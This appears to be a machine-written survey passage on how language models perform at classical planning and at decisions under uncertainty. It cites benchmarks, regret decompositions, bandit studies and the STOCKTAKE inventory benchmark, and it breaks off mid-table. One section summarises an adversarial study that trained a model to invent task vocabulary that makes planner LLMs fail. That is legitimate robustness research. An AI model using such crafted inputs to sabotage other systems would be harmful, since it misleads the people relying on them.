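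o1-preview still struggled with larger tasks, solving only 23.6% of 110 ordinary tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans took 20 to 40 steps. Longer plans offer more chances to make a mistake, but the error rate per step must also have risen as the tasks grew. A constant rate would have predicted a score of about 65%, even if every small task had needed only two steps and every large one 40. One possible cause is that this early version seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning text it could write.

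The researchers also changed 100 tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. With ordinary names, o1-preview recognised 27% of these as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19% and wrote a full but faulty plan for 54%. With random strings as names, it recognised only 16% and also declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible. A user therefore couldn't rely on the model either when it gave a plan or when it said that none existed.

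The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard tasks in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. On the ordinary tasks, o1-preview took 40 seconds each and cost about $42 per 100 tasks.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, found a similar gap on 93 tasks from five competition domains. The best language models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, each solved 63.4% of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved 91, each within ten minutes. The language models did well with blocks and lifts but badly in two more tightly constrained domains, where a robot mixes drinks or tidies a house. Most of their failures were faulty plans, but o1 sometimes wrongly reported that no plan existed, and the two Gemini models sometimes ran out of space before they finished.

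### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used much larger tasks. They generated 360 new ones, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 470 passengers in a lift domain. Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools.

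The 2026 revision of this paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer language models and stronger planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner solved 234. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, or 94% as many as before.

The totals hide large differences between domains. These results from the first version compare GPT-5 with LAMA, a well-known planner:

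| Tasks solved, out of 45 | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 |
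| Total, out of 360 | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks overall. GPT-5 solved 50 more than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner, but in the other domains it solved 122 to LAMA's 171. LAMA did better in Blocksworld, Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowed the gap in those other domains. It solved 245 tasks in total, at most 90 of them in Childsnack and Spanner, so it solved at least 155 of the remaining 270. It can't have beaten LAMA in Miconic, where LAMA solved every task.

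Spanner tasks look easy but can be hard for planners. An agent walks to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and uses them to tighten nuts. In the usual version, each spanner works only once and the agent can't go back for more, so a reader of the rules can see that it should pick up every spanner it passes. But many planners make estimates as if actions never deleted facts. Under that assumption, one spanner can tighten every nut, so the estimates give the planner no reason to collect the others. This probably explains why LAMA solved only small Spanner tasks, with plans of up to 21 steps.

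Memory may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four disguised domains it regularly recognised. But to identify Sokoban from random strings, it had to work out from the preconditions and effects that something was pushing boxes around a grid. It still had to find a plan for a layout it had probably never seen.

The language models in the first version also wrote several valid plans with more than 500 steps. A model needs 99.86% accuracy per step to have a 50% chance of completing 500 steps. The puzzle tests of early 2025, in which language models often failed within a few hundred moves, are therefore a poor guide to what later models can do.

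LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models tested in the first version, needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of GPU memory. The first version's GPT-5 runs cost about $100, or 14 cents per task. That price may be low for a single delivery plan, but not for a robot that has to replan every second.

In all these comparisons, any valid plan counts as a success, however long it is, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead doesn't show how it would compare with planners that guarantee the shortest or otherwise optimal plan.

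### What coverage leaves out

Coverage treats a language model's faulty plan like a planner's missing one, and this difference could matter more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead. Suppose that a valid plan is worth 1, no plan is worth 0, a faulty plan costs c, and all 115 of Gemini's failures were faulty plans. Its results are then worth 245 − 115c, compared with 234 for the planner. The two are equal when

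c = (245 − 234) / 115 ≈ 0.096

So the language model's lead disappears once a faulty plan causes a loss of about a tenth of a valid plan's value. For a robot or a delivery company, the loss could easily be larger. A validator prevents this loss, but it needs a formal description of the task.

The lead of 11 tasks out of 360 is also small for a test with one attempt per task. Another sample of the same size could plausibly reverse it, and a different choice of domains certainly could. More resources might raise either score, since the planners had to stop after 30 minutes and the language model might solve some of the tasks it failed on a second attempt.

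Language models and classical planners fail on different tasks, so a user with a validator can solve more tasks by running both. GPT-5 solved three Floortile tasks that LAMA could not. Together they solved at least 257 of the 360 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

### How much the names still matter

The effect of disguised names varies widely between language models. In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld tasks. They replaced a growing share of the action and relation names with meaningless ones, such as "act3" for "stack", but kept the tasks and their shortest plans the same.

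| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Qwen attempted every task at every level, so the loss came entirely from faulty plans. The overall decline is clear enough, but it is only 11 tasks. In a separate test, the same language model solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of 40 disguised ones, a result Debnath and colleagues could not explain. The sample of tasks may therefore affect the score about as much as the names do.

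Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the most damaging vocabulary rather than using random names. They trained a small language model to invent new names for the terms in a task and rewarded it whenever another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed to find a plan. The reward was larger for names further in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

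Two other reasoning models were tested with the resulting names. In Unlock, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key and open a door, and in Go To Object it only has to reach a particular object.

| Successful plans | Original names | Random words | Names found by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Go To Object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
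| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The drop in performance on the two grid tasks is striking because the tasks are so easy. In Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 also largely stopped correcting itself when the names caused it to fail. Words such as "wait" appeared about 4 times in its reasoning instead of 61. In Blocksworld, o4-mini did almost as well with the trained names as with random words. Error feedback from a validator also helped. With this feedback and up to three attempts, DeepSeek-R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with the trained names.

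When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the names back into ordinary words, it recovered most of the meanings and planned well from its own translation. GPT-4, an older model, had failed even when given the correct translation. The weakness seems to have changed, because GPT-4 could not plan reliably in any vocabulary, while DeepSeek-R1 could plan but often failed to translate the task first unless told to.

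A result in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this progress. GPT-5.2 scored 6.2% when it planned directly, apparently on PlanBench's 600 disguised Blocksworld tasks. The much older o1-preview solved 52.8% of such tasks, and GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 far larger ones with random names. The simplest explanation would be that GPT-5.2, which can answer with or without long reasoning, was run without it. The score may therefore understate what GPT-5.2 can do.

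### Judging which tasks are hard

Debnath and colleagues compared a classical heuristic, a trained network, a language model and some simpler methods as predictors of plan length. The tasks came from ordinary Blocksworld, disguised Blocksworld and a delivery domain. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Classical heuristic, no training | 0.931 |
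| Language model, rating one task at a time | 0.826 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.802 |
| Linear regression on 28 features | 0.707 |
| Language model, comparing pairs of tasks | 0.524 |
| Trained retrieval network (ARC) | 0.400 |

The language model, again Qwen 2.5-72B, received 20 tasks from other domains with the lengths of their shortest plans, then rated each new task from 0 to 100. It came second, narrowly ahead of counting the goals, but the researchers tested it on fewer tasks than the other methods. The retrieval network's low score reflects a poor design more than a general limit of training, since a simple regression trained on the same domains did much better.

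A good estimate of plan length doesn't show whether a language model will find the plan. Renaming leaves the length unchanged but can make the language model fail, and Qwen solved none of 40 delivery tasks even though tasks in that domain often had short plans. Debnath and colleagues therefore tested rules for sending each task to Qwen or to a planner. After calibration on 140 of Qwen's results, the rule based on ARC led to solutions for 99% to 100% of tasks, but sending every task to the planner would have scored 100% because the planner had no time limit. In the delivery domain, a rule can reach 99% only by sending almost every task to the planner.

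### Two planning abilities

Language models may be good at one part of planning and poor at another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using the answers of 11 open-weight language models to 1,040 questions of eight types. Some types concerned single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concerned everything that could happen later, including reachability, which is whether a fact can ever become true, and landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as "package in truck" in the delivery example.

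The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With a single ability θ and a difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If ability equals difficulty, this chance is one half. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, with the chances multiplied together:

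P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the chance of a right answer is the product of the two factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance is 0.18, and raising the first to 1 increases it only to 0.20.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers single steps, and the second *structural enumeration*, which covers reachability and landmarks. Language models that were larger or used longer chains of thought were better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version, so the statistical fit alone is modest evidence for two abilities. The different effects of model size and longer reasoning are more persuasive.

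An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B supports the division. On reachability questions, the model scored 56.9% with a chain of thought and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a complete list of what was reachable. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. But missing lists can't explain all of its errors, since even a complete list raised its score only from 6.9% to 10.0% on questions about which actions could ever become possible.

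The division fits the results for o1-preview, which was good at finding short plans but poor at recognising that a goal was unreachable. It may also help explain GPT-5's uneven results. A simple rule works for every Spanner task, while Sokoban requires looking ahead, because a box pushed into a corner can't come out. However, Huang and colleagues tested no language models with more than 27 billion parameters and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini series, so their finding that size and longer reasoning hardly improve structural enumeration may not hold for those systems.

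### Why the results disagree

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear when the language models and task sizes stand side by side:

| Language model | Tasks | Original names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3 to 5 blocks | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B (2024) | 2 to 8 blocks | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | 37.3% to 52.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Eight domains, up to hundreds of objects | 56.9% | 42.2% |
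| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Eight domains, up to hundreds of objects | 68.1% | 64.2% |

GPT-5's tasks were far larger than o1-preview's, so its 56.9% can't be compared directly with o1-preview's 97.8%. Debnath and colleagues ran their renaming test on a language model from 2024, though they published it seven months after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also cite a 2023 paper to say that leading language models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning tasks, which is no longer true.

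The debate over whether language models can plan is partly about evidence and partly about what "plan" means. Kambhampati claimed that the models' success depends on familiar text and would vanish without familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on problems that use random strings as names contradicts this. A defender could reply that the model retrieves familiar structures instead of familiar words, but if retrieval includes recognising a disguised problem and solving a new, larger instance of it, it is hard to distinguish from reasoning. The results with trained vocabularies support the sceptics better, because they show that a reasoning model can fail on an easy task for reasons unrelated to the task's logic. Nobody has yet published a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro with trained vocabularies.

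The other claim is that a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. No test score can refute this. If planning requires such a guarantee, neither language models nor people plan. But the best language models now find valid plans for new tasks from a description of the rules about as well as the best planners in this test, so they do plan in that weaker sense.

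## Language models and optimal policies under uncertainty

A decision made under uncertainty can be right and still turn out badly. For example, an operator can be right to repair every machine that sets off the alarm, even though two out of three have nothing wrong with them. A plan can be judged by whether it reaches its goal, but a test of decisions under uncertainty has to compare each choice with the best one the evidence allowed. By this standard, some language models now make no errors on simple, fully specified problems, but in longer tasks some do worse than a rule that ignores most of the evidence.

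### Wrong beliefs and wrong actions

After the alarm, the probability of a fault is one third, so leaving the machine alone costs 33.3 on average and repairing it costs 20. If a language model ignores the alarm, reports a probability of 10% and recommends leaving the machine alone, it has made a belief error, since that recommendation would be right if the probability were 10%. If it reports 33% and still recommends leaving the machine alone, the probability is correct and the model has made an action error. Either error costs the operator 13.3 on average, but practice with Bayes' rule would correct only the belief error.

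Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two errors with a formula. Let p\* be the correct probability given the evidence, q the probability that the model reports, and L(a, p\*) the average cost of action a when p\* is correct. The model chooses a, the best action is a\*, and a_q is the action that would be best if q were correct. Then

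L(a, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*) = [L(a_q, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)] + [L(a, p\*) − L(a_q, p\*)]

The left side is the *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best action. The first bracket is the part due to the reported belief, and the second is the part due to not acting on it. For the alarm, they come to this:

| Reported probability | Recommendation | Due to belief | Due to action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
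| 10% | Wait | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 33% | Wait | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 10% | Repair | 13.3 | −13.3 | 0 |
| 90% | Repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the model chooses a better action than its reported belief justifies, perhaps because it based the choice on a different belief. In the last row, the belief is badly wrong, but the error costs nothing at this repair price.

Sun and colleagues gave language models tables of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. They asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in separate conversations, for a decision under nine different pairs of costs. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) had no regret. Regret appeared as features were added, and at these settings most of it came from the models' beliefs.

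Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's actions led to far larger losses, even on the easiest problems. When the researchers told it the probability, it chose the action with the lower expected loss only 87% to 90% of the time, while with reasoning it did so reliably.

Some of the belief errors may be due to the test. The correct probability depended on how many features a case had, not on which ones, and the prompt didn't explain this. When the researchers scored the answers by a rule that depended on which features a case had, the part of the regret due to belief errors fell.

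### Regret and exploration

In a bandit problem, the decision maker learns about an option only by choosing it, whereas an alarm provides evidence whatever the operator does. Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.4 and option B pays 1 with probability 0.6. The player has 100 rounds and doesn't know these probabilities. Each choice of A adds 0.2 to the regret, which here measures the shortfall from always choosing B.

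A greedy player tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average. If A pays the first time and B doesn't, B's average stays at zero and the player never returns to it. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and leads to a regret of 19.8, nearly twice the expected regret of 10 from choosing by coin toss every round. To avoid this, the player has to *explore*, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. *Exploiting* means choosing the option that looks best so far.

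Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard algorithm for bandits, adds a bonus to each option's average that shrinks as the option is tried more often. In a common version, the score after t rounds for an option chosen n times is

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

If A has paid in four of ten tries and B has failed in its only try, A scores 0.4 + 0.69 = 1.09 and B scores 0 + 2.19 = 2.19, so UCB tries B again. Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, samples a payoff rate for each option from that option's current probability distribution and chooses the option with the highest sample.

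Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). One of the five options gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best option early on and never returned to it. The greedy algorithm often fails this way too. In 48% of its 100-round runs, it never chose the best option in the second half, compared with 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

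The only combination of language model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for a chain of thought, and summarized each option's average payoff and number of tries. GPT-4 failed to explore well when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the summary.

### The gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures in Google's Gemma 2 language models from 2024. Given ten options and 50 rounds, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 options on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. They tried almost no new options after the first ten rounds. Without a chain of thought, all three models tried only two or three options.

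The smallest version also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had produced poor rewards. The largest version rarely did this, but it settled too early on the best option it had found so far.

The researchers then asked the 27-billion version to write out the UCB rule, calculate each option's score and act on the result. It correctly identified the option with the highest score 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only about 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it chose the best of the options it had already tried. This is an example of the *knowing-doing gap*, in which a language model states or calculates the right answer but acts otherwise. Performance improved greatly when a program made the models try every option once at the start, which shows that much of the problem here was a failure to try new options.

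Reinforcement learning fixed part of the problem. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller versions on their own chains of thought, using the bandit's payoffs as rewards, and regret fell for both. The share of options that the smallest version tried rose by about 12 percentage points to roughly half, and an extra reward for trying untried options raised it to 70%. The model also became less likely to repeat frequent actions, though it still did so when its history contained many repetitions.

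Its regret was still higher than UCB's. A version trained to imitate 32,000 recorded runs of UCB did better, with about the same regret as UCB. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is less direct, because they measured the gap in the largest version but report the main training results for the two smaller ones.

Longer reasoning seems to help more with using evidence than with gathering it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026 conference paper) tested the two separately and found large gains in drawing conclusions but only modest gains in choosing what to observe. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and people on bandit tasks. In a ten-round task with two options, reasoning models sought out uncertain options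 about as much as people did. In a 300-round task with four options whose payoffs drifted, the models did so less effectively than people, although their regret was sometimes similar.

### STOCKTAKE

Most practical decisions also depend on hidden conditions that change over time. In Deb and Krishnan's *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark with results from July 2026, a language model manages the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week it reads a dashboard, writes down its reasons and places an order. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

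Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, a supplier's condition, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each factor switches randomly between normal and stressed conditions and produces a weekly reading. Most readings are noisy, and two are misleading by design. The supplier's scorecard rates its condition one grade too high, and canal traffic falls just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

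The task is a POMDP, and exact beliefs are usually hard to compute for one of this size. But in this task the factors don't influence each other and the orders don't influence them, so a program can track each factor separately. It can also fix all the events in advance, so every policy is tested on the same 26 weeks.

The reference policy has no access to the hidden factors and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule from the same dashboard that the language model reads. Each week it draws about 200 possible futures from those beliefs and chooses from a short list the action with the lowest average cost across those futures.

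If the reference policy had information the language model lacked, good decisions would look like mistakes. An operator who could see which machines were faulty would repair only those, at an average cost of 2 per machine. The best policy for an operator who has only the alarm costs 6.4 per machine. Compared with the first operator, a language model that used the alarm perfectly would appear to waste 4.4 per machine, and nobody could tell from the score whether the loss came from missing information or poor judgement.

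The *skill score* places each language model between the reference policy and a simple ordering rule. Under this rule, each week's order brings the stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units, regardless of the readings on hidden factors.

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of language model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

A skill score of 0 means a model's costs match those of the simple rule, and a score of 1 means they match those of the reference. In one scenario, costs were $9,101 for the rule, $6,932 for the reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, which gives the model a skill score of 0.26.

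Two other measures come from the written reasons, which a separate language model checks for mentions of each factor. *Detection lag* is the average number of weeks from the start of a problem to its first mention, counting only the problems that the model detects. The *knowing-doing rate* is how often the importer still ran out of stock in weeks when the model had correctly identified a problem. Each language model played 50 scenarios once each, with 283 hidden problems in total.

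| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 88% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Detection lag, in weeks | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average skill | 0.49 | 0.62 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Median skill | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Cheaper than the simple rule, out of 50 | 40 | 42 | 28 | 21 |
| Knowing-doing rate | 34% | 26% | 26% | 24% |

All four models noticed most problems almost immediately. The two with negative average scores were the quickest, so their low scores did not come from trouble noticing problems. DeepSeek's average is somewhat misleading, because it beat the simple rule in more than half of the scenarios but did much worse than the rule in some of the others.

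The knowing-doing rate is a poor way to rank the models. A model can keep the rate low by buying so much expensive protection that it never runs out of stock. The rate also depends on how severe the problems are. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it had identified a problem than when it had missed one, probably because severe problems are easier to detect and harder to withstand.

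In individual scenarios, the models failed in opposite directions. Claude correctly identified a long port blockage but counted 104 units in transit as usable stock, although many were stuck behind it. It stopped ordering by sea and spent the last four weeks with nothing to sell. DeepSeek correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then locked in freight prices for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units when it already had 117 on the way. It was still paying for these measures after the canal reopened, and its skill in that scenario was −1.45. GPT-5.4 more often did too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in a price, even though it mentioned the spikes.

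Deb and Krishnan conclude that language models fail mainly at choosing actions (control) rather than at estimating the hidden state. The evidence only partly supports this, because a model can name a problem correctly and still have a wrong belief about it. For example, if a model predicts that the port will clear next week when congestion usually lasts much longer, its belief is wrong, but the benchmark still counts the diagnosis as correct. The reference policy is also given the true probabilities of each change, while the language models receive only a description in words. This could explain some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and a perfect score. It explains scores below zero less well, since the simple rule ignores the readings.

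### Beliefs inside the network

A language model's written reasons may also leave out information that the network contains. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to read beliefs from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a word game with a hidden impostor, poker, and repeated games in which they chose A or B against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. In four of five comparisons, the probes identified the hidden fact more accurately than the models did when asked.

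In the early rounds, the internal beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Later changes were too small, and by round ten of the repeated games their correlation with the correct changes had fallen by more than half.

The models also made poor use of the beliefs they had. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the belief the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best play. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed the models' actions but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

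The 95% figure is weak evidence of sophisticated hidden knowledge, because the belief in question is close to a count of how often the opponent has chosen A. A simple predictor trained on the visible history estimated it almost as well as the probe did. The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, without any written reasoning. The result therefore shows that the models failed to use readily available information when they had to answer at once, and they might have done better with a chain of thought.

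### When more history makes decisions worse

It seems natural to help a decision maker by showing it the results of its earlier actions. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, found that this often made small language models worse. The models had to reach a target in a grid within 100 steps, and the researchers added one kind of information at a time to the prompt. For comparison, they trained a network on each grid with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

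| | 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 9×9 grid with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| + chain of thought | 98% | 94% | 36% |
| + effects of earlier moves | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| + reward for each move | 93% | 63% | 18% |
| + total reward | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| + summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| Network trained with PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |

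Llama did worse than random moves on every grid when the prompt included its own strategy summary. The even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B was less consistent, scoring 0% on the 5×5 grid when the prompt included the effects of earlier moves but 88% when it included everything. These models seem sensitive to almost any change in the prompt, so the results don't show that feedback harms language models in general. The comparison with PPO also favours the PPO network because it was trained on each grid beforehand.

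Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about history in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked five much stronger language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose experiments over ten rounds. In each round, the model proposed a few candidates, such as protein variants or combinations of reaction conditions, and a program looked up their measured results in an existing dataset. The main alternative was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, estimates the value and uncertainty of every untested candidate, and uses both to pick the next batch.

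No set-up for the language models matched the best statistical method on average across the seven datasets, though language models did beat it on two, one of solar-cell materials and one of short self-assembling peptides. Giving the models the candidates' real names and properties, instead of disguising the task as an unrelated puzzle, let them use their knowledge of chemistry. The estimated benefit was small, about one batch of experiments, and so uncertain that the true benefit could be zero.

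Akke and colleagues also tested how the models updated their beliefs, using a method that doesn't require knowing the correct beliefs. A rational decision maker can't predict which way its beliefs will move next, because if it could, it would already have changed them. The language models failed this test because their high estimates tended to fall and their low ones tended to rise, which is a sign of overreaction to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later, and the later updates were better calibrated.

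The models' reasoning text mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but this stated intention had almost no relation to how new the chosen candidates were. The models kept proposing small variations on candidates already in the prompt, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. A tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. When the researchers also removed past results from the prompt, so that the tool was the only way to learn from the data, the models explored about as widely as Thompson sampling. Their scores didn't clearly improve, however, because some of the datasets reward local search.

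Akke and colleagues describe this as a lack of competence rather than a knowing-doing gap like Gemma 2's, where the model calculated which option to try and then chose another. These models tried to explore but couldn't tell which candidates were uncertain, so they need an outside estimate of the uncertainty more than encouragement to explore.

### Learning from good guesses and from right answers

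A Bayesian method can also be used to teach a language model. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. After five rounds, a good assistant should have a fair idea of how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The task had only 624 possible users, so a program could update the probability of each one exactly.

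The language models, all from 2025 or earlier, mostly stopped improving after the first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the same work, notes that untrained models often default to simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. One set of copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user really preferred. The other learned from the Bayesian method, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of correct recommendations on new sets of flights was as follows:

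| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37% | 37% |
| Trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian method's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian method itself | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from the guesses, scoring 13 and 15 points higher than the copies trained on right answers. The skill carried over to hotel recommendations and to a shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian method would be hard to write.

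Training a network on the Bayesian method's guesses works better than training it on right answers, even though some guesses are wrong, because the right answer often depends on something the assistant can't know yet. Suppose that, given the evidence so far, the user will prefer flight 1 with probability 50%, flight 2 with 30% and flight 3 with 20%. The Bayesian method recommends flight 1 every time, but flight 1 is the right answer only half the time, and nothing in the network's input explains the other half. With right answers, the network would need about 70 similar cases before flight 1 had a 97% chance of appearing more often than flight 2. The Bayesian guesses show how the recommendation follows from the evidence, without this random variation.

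With unlimited data, this luck would average out, and both kinds of training should lead to the same recommendations in the flight task. In the alarm example, though, a network trained on the hindsight labels described earlier would learn to ignore the alarm no matter how many cases it was given.

The Bayesian teacher also has the advantage of built-in information about which preferences are possible and how users choose, and its guesses pass some of that information to the network trained on them. This kind of teaching therefore needs an explicit model for at least one task, even if the trained network can then do without one on other tasks.

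In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the same fine-tuned networks to find out what the two kinds of training had changed. The copy of Gemma trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian method 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on right answers. The first copy's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the option the Bayesian method ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the other copy.

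The researchers used probes to read each network's belief about the user's preferences, then passed that belief to a program that calculated the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the Bayesian method by 2 points, to 86%, for the copy trained on guesses, and by 9 points, to 78%, for the copy trained on right answers. About half of the original 15-point gap between the copies therefore came from the second copy's worse beliefs, and about half from its worse use of them.

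Swapping beliefs between the networks gave similar results. Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted activations that represent a particular preference and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should. The copy trained on guesses scored 77% and the copy trained on right answers scored 52%, where chance is about 50%. The second copy rose to 61% when given activations from the first, so better beliefs helped but didn't make up for its weaker use of them. The researchers had to change many positions and layers at once to get any effect, which suggests that neither network stores its belief in one place.

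Sun and colleagues found that improving a language model's beliefs doesn't automatically improve its decisions, or vice versa. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on hail forecasts, clinical notes and tables of invented data. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly changed the reported probabilities, perhaps because the model had learned to choose actions directly from the evidence.

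Mixing the two kinds of training improved both abilities, whether or not the model stated a probability before it decided. Sun and colleagues also tried rewarding the model first for an accurate probability and then for an action consistent with it. This method was among the best when the probability remained in the conversation, but much of the benefit disappeared when the model had to decide without its earlier answer.

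## Language models that write the model or have their answers checked

A language model's mistakes do less damage when a program does the work that the language model does badly. There are four common ways to divide a decision problem between the two, and each removes different errors.

| The language model | The program | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes an answer | Checks it | Faulty answers | Answers the language model never finds |
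| Writes the formal description | Searches for a plan | Faulty steps and poor searches | Mistakes in the description |
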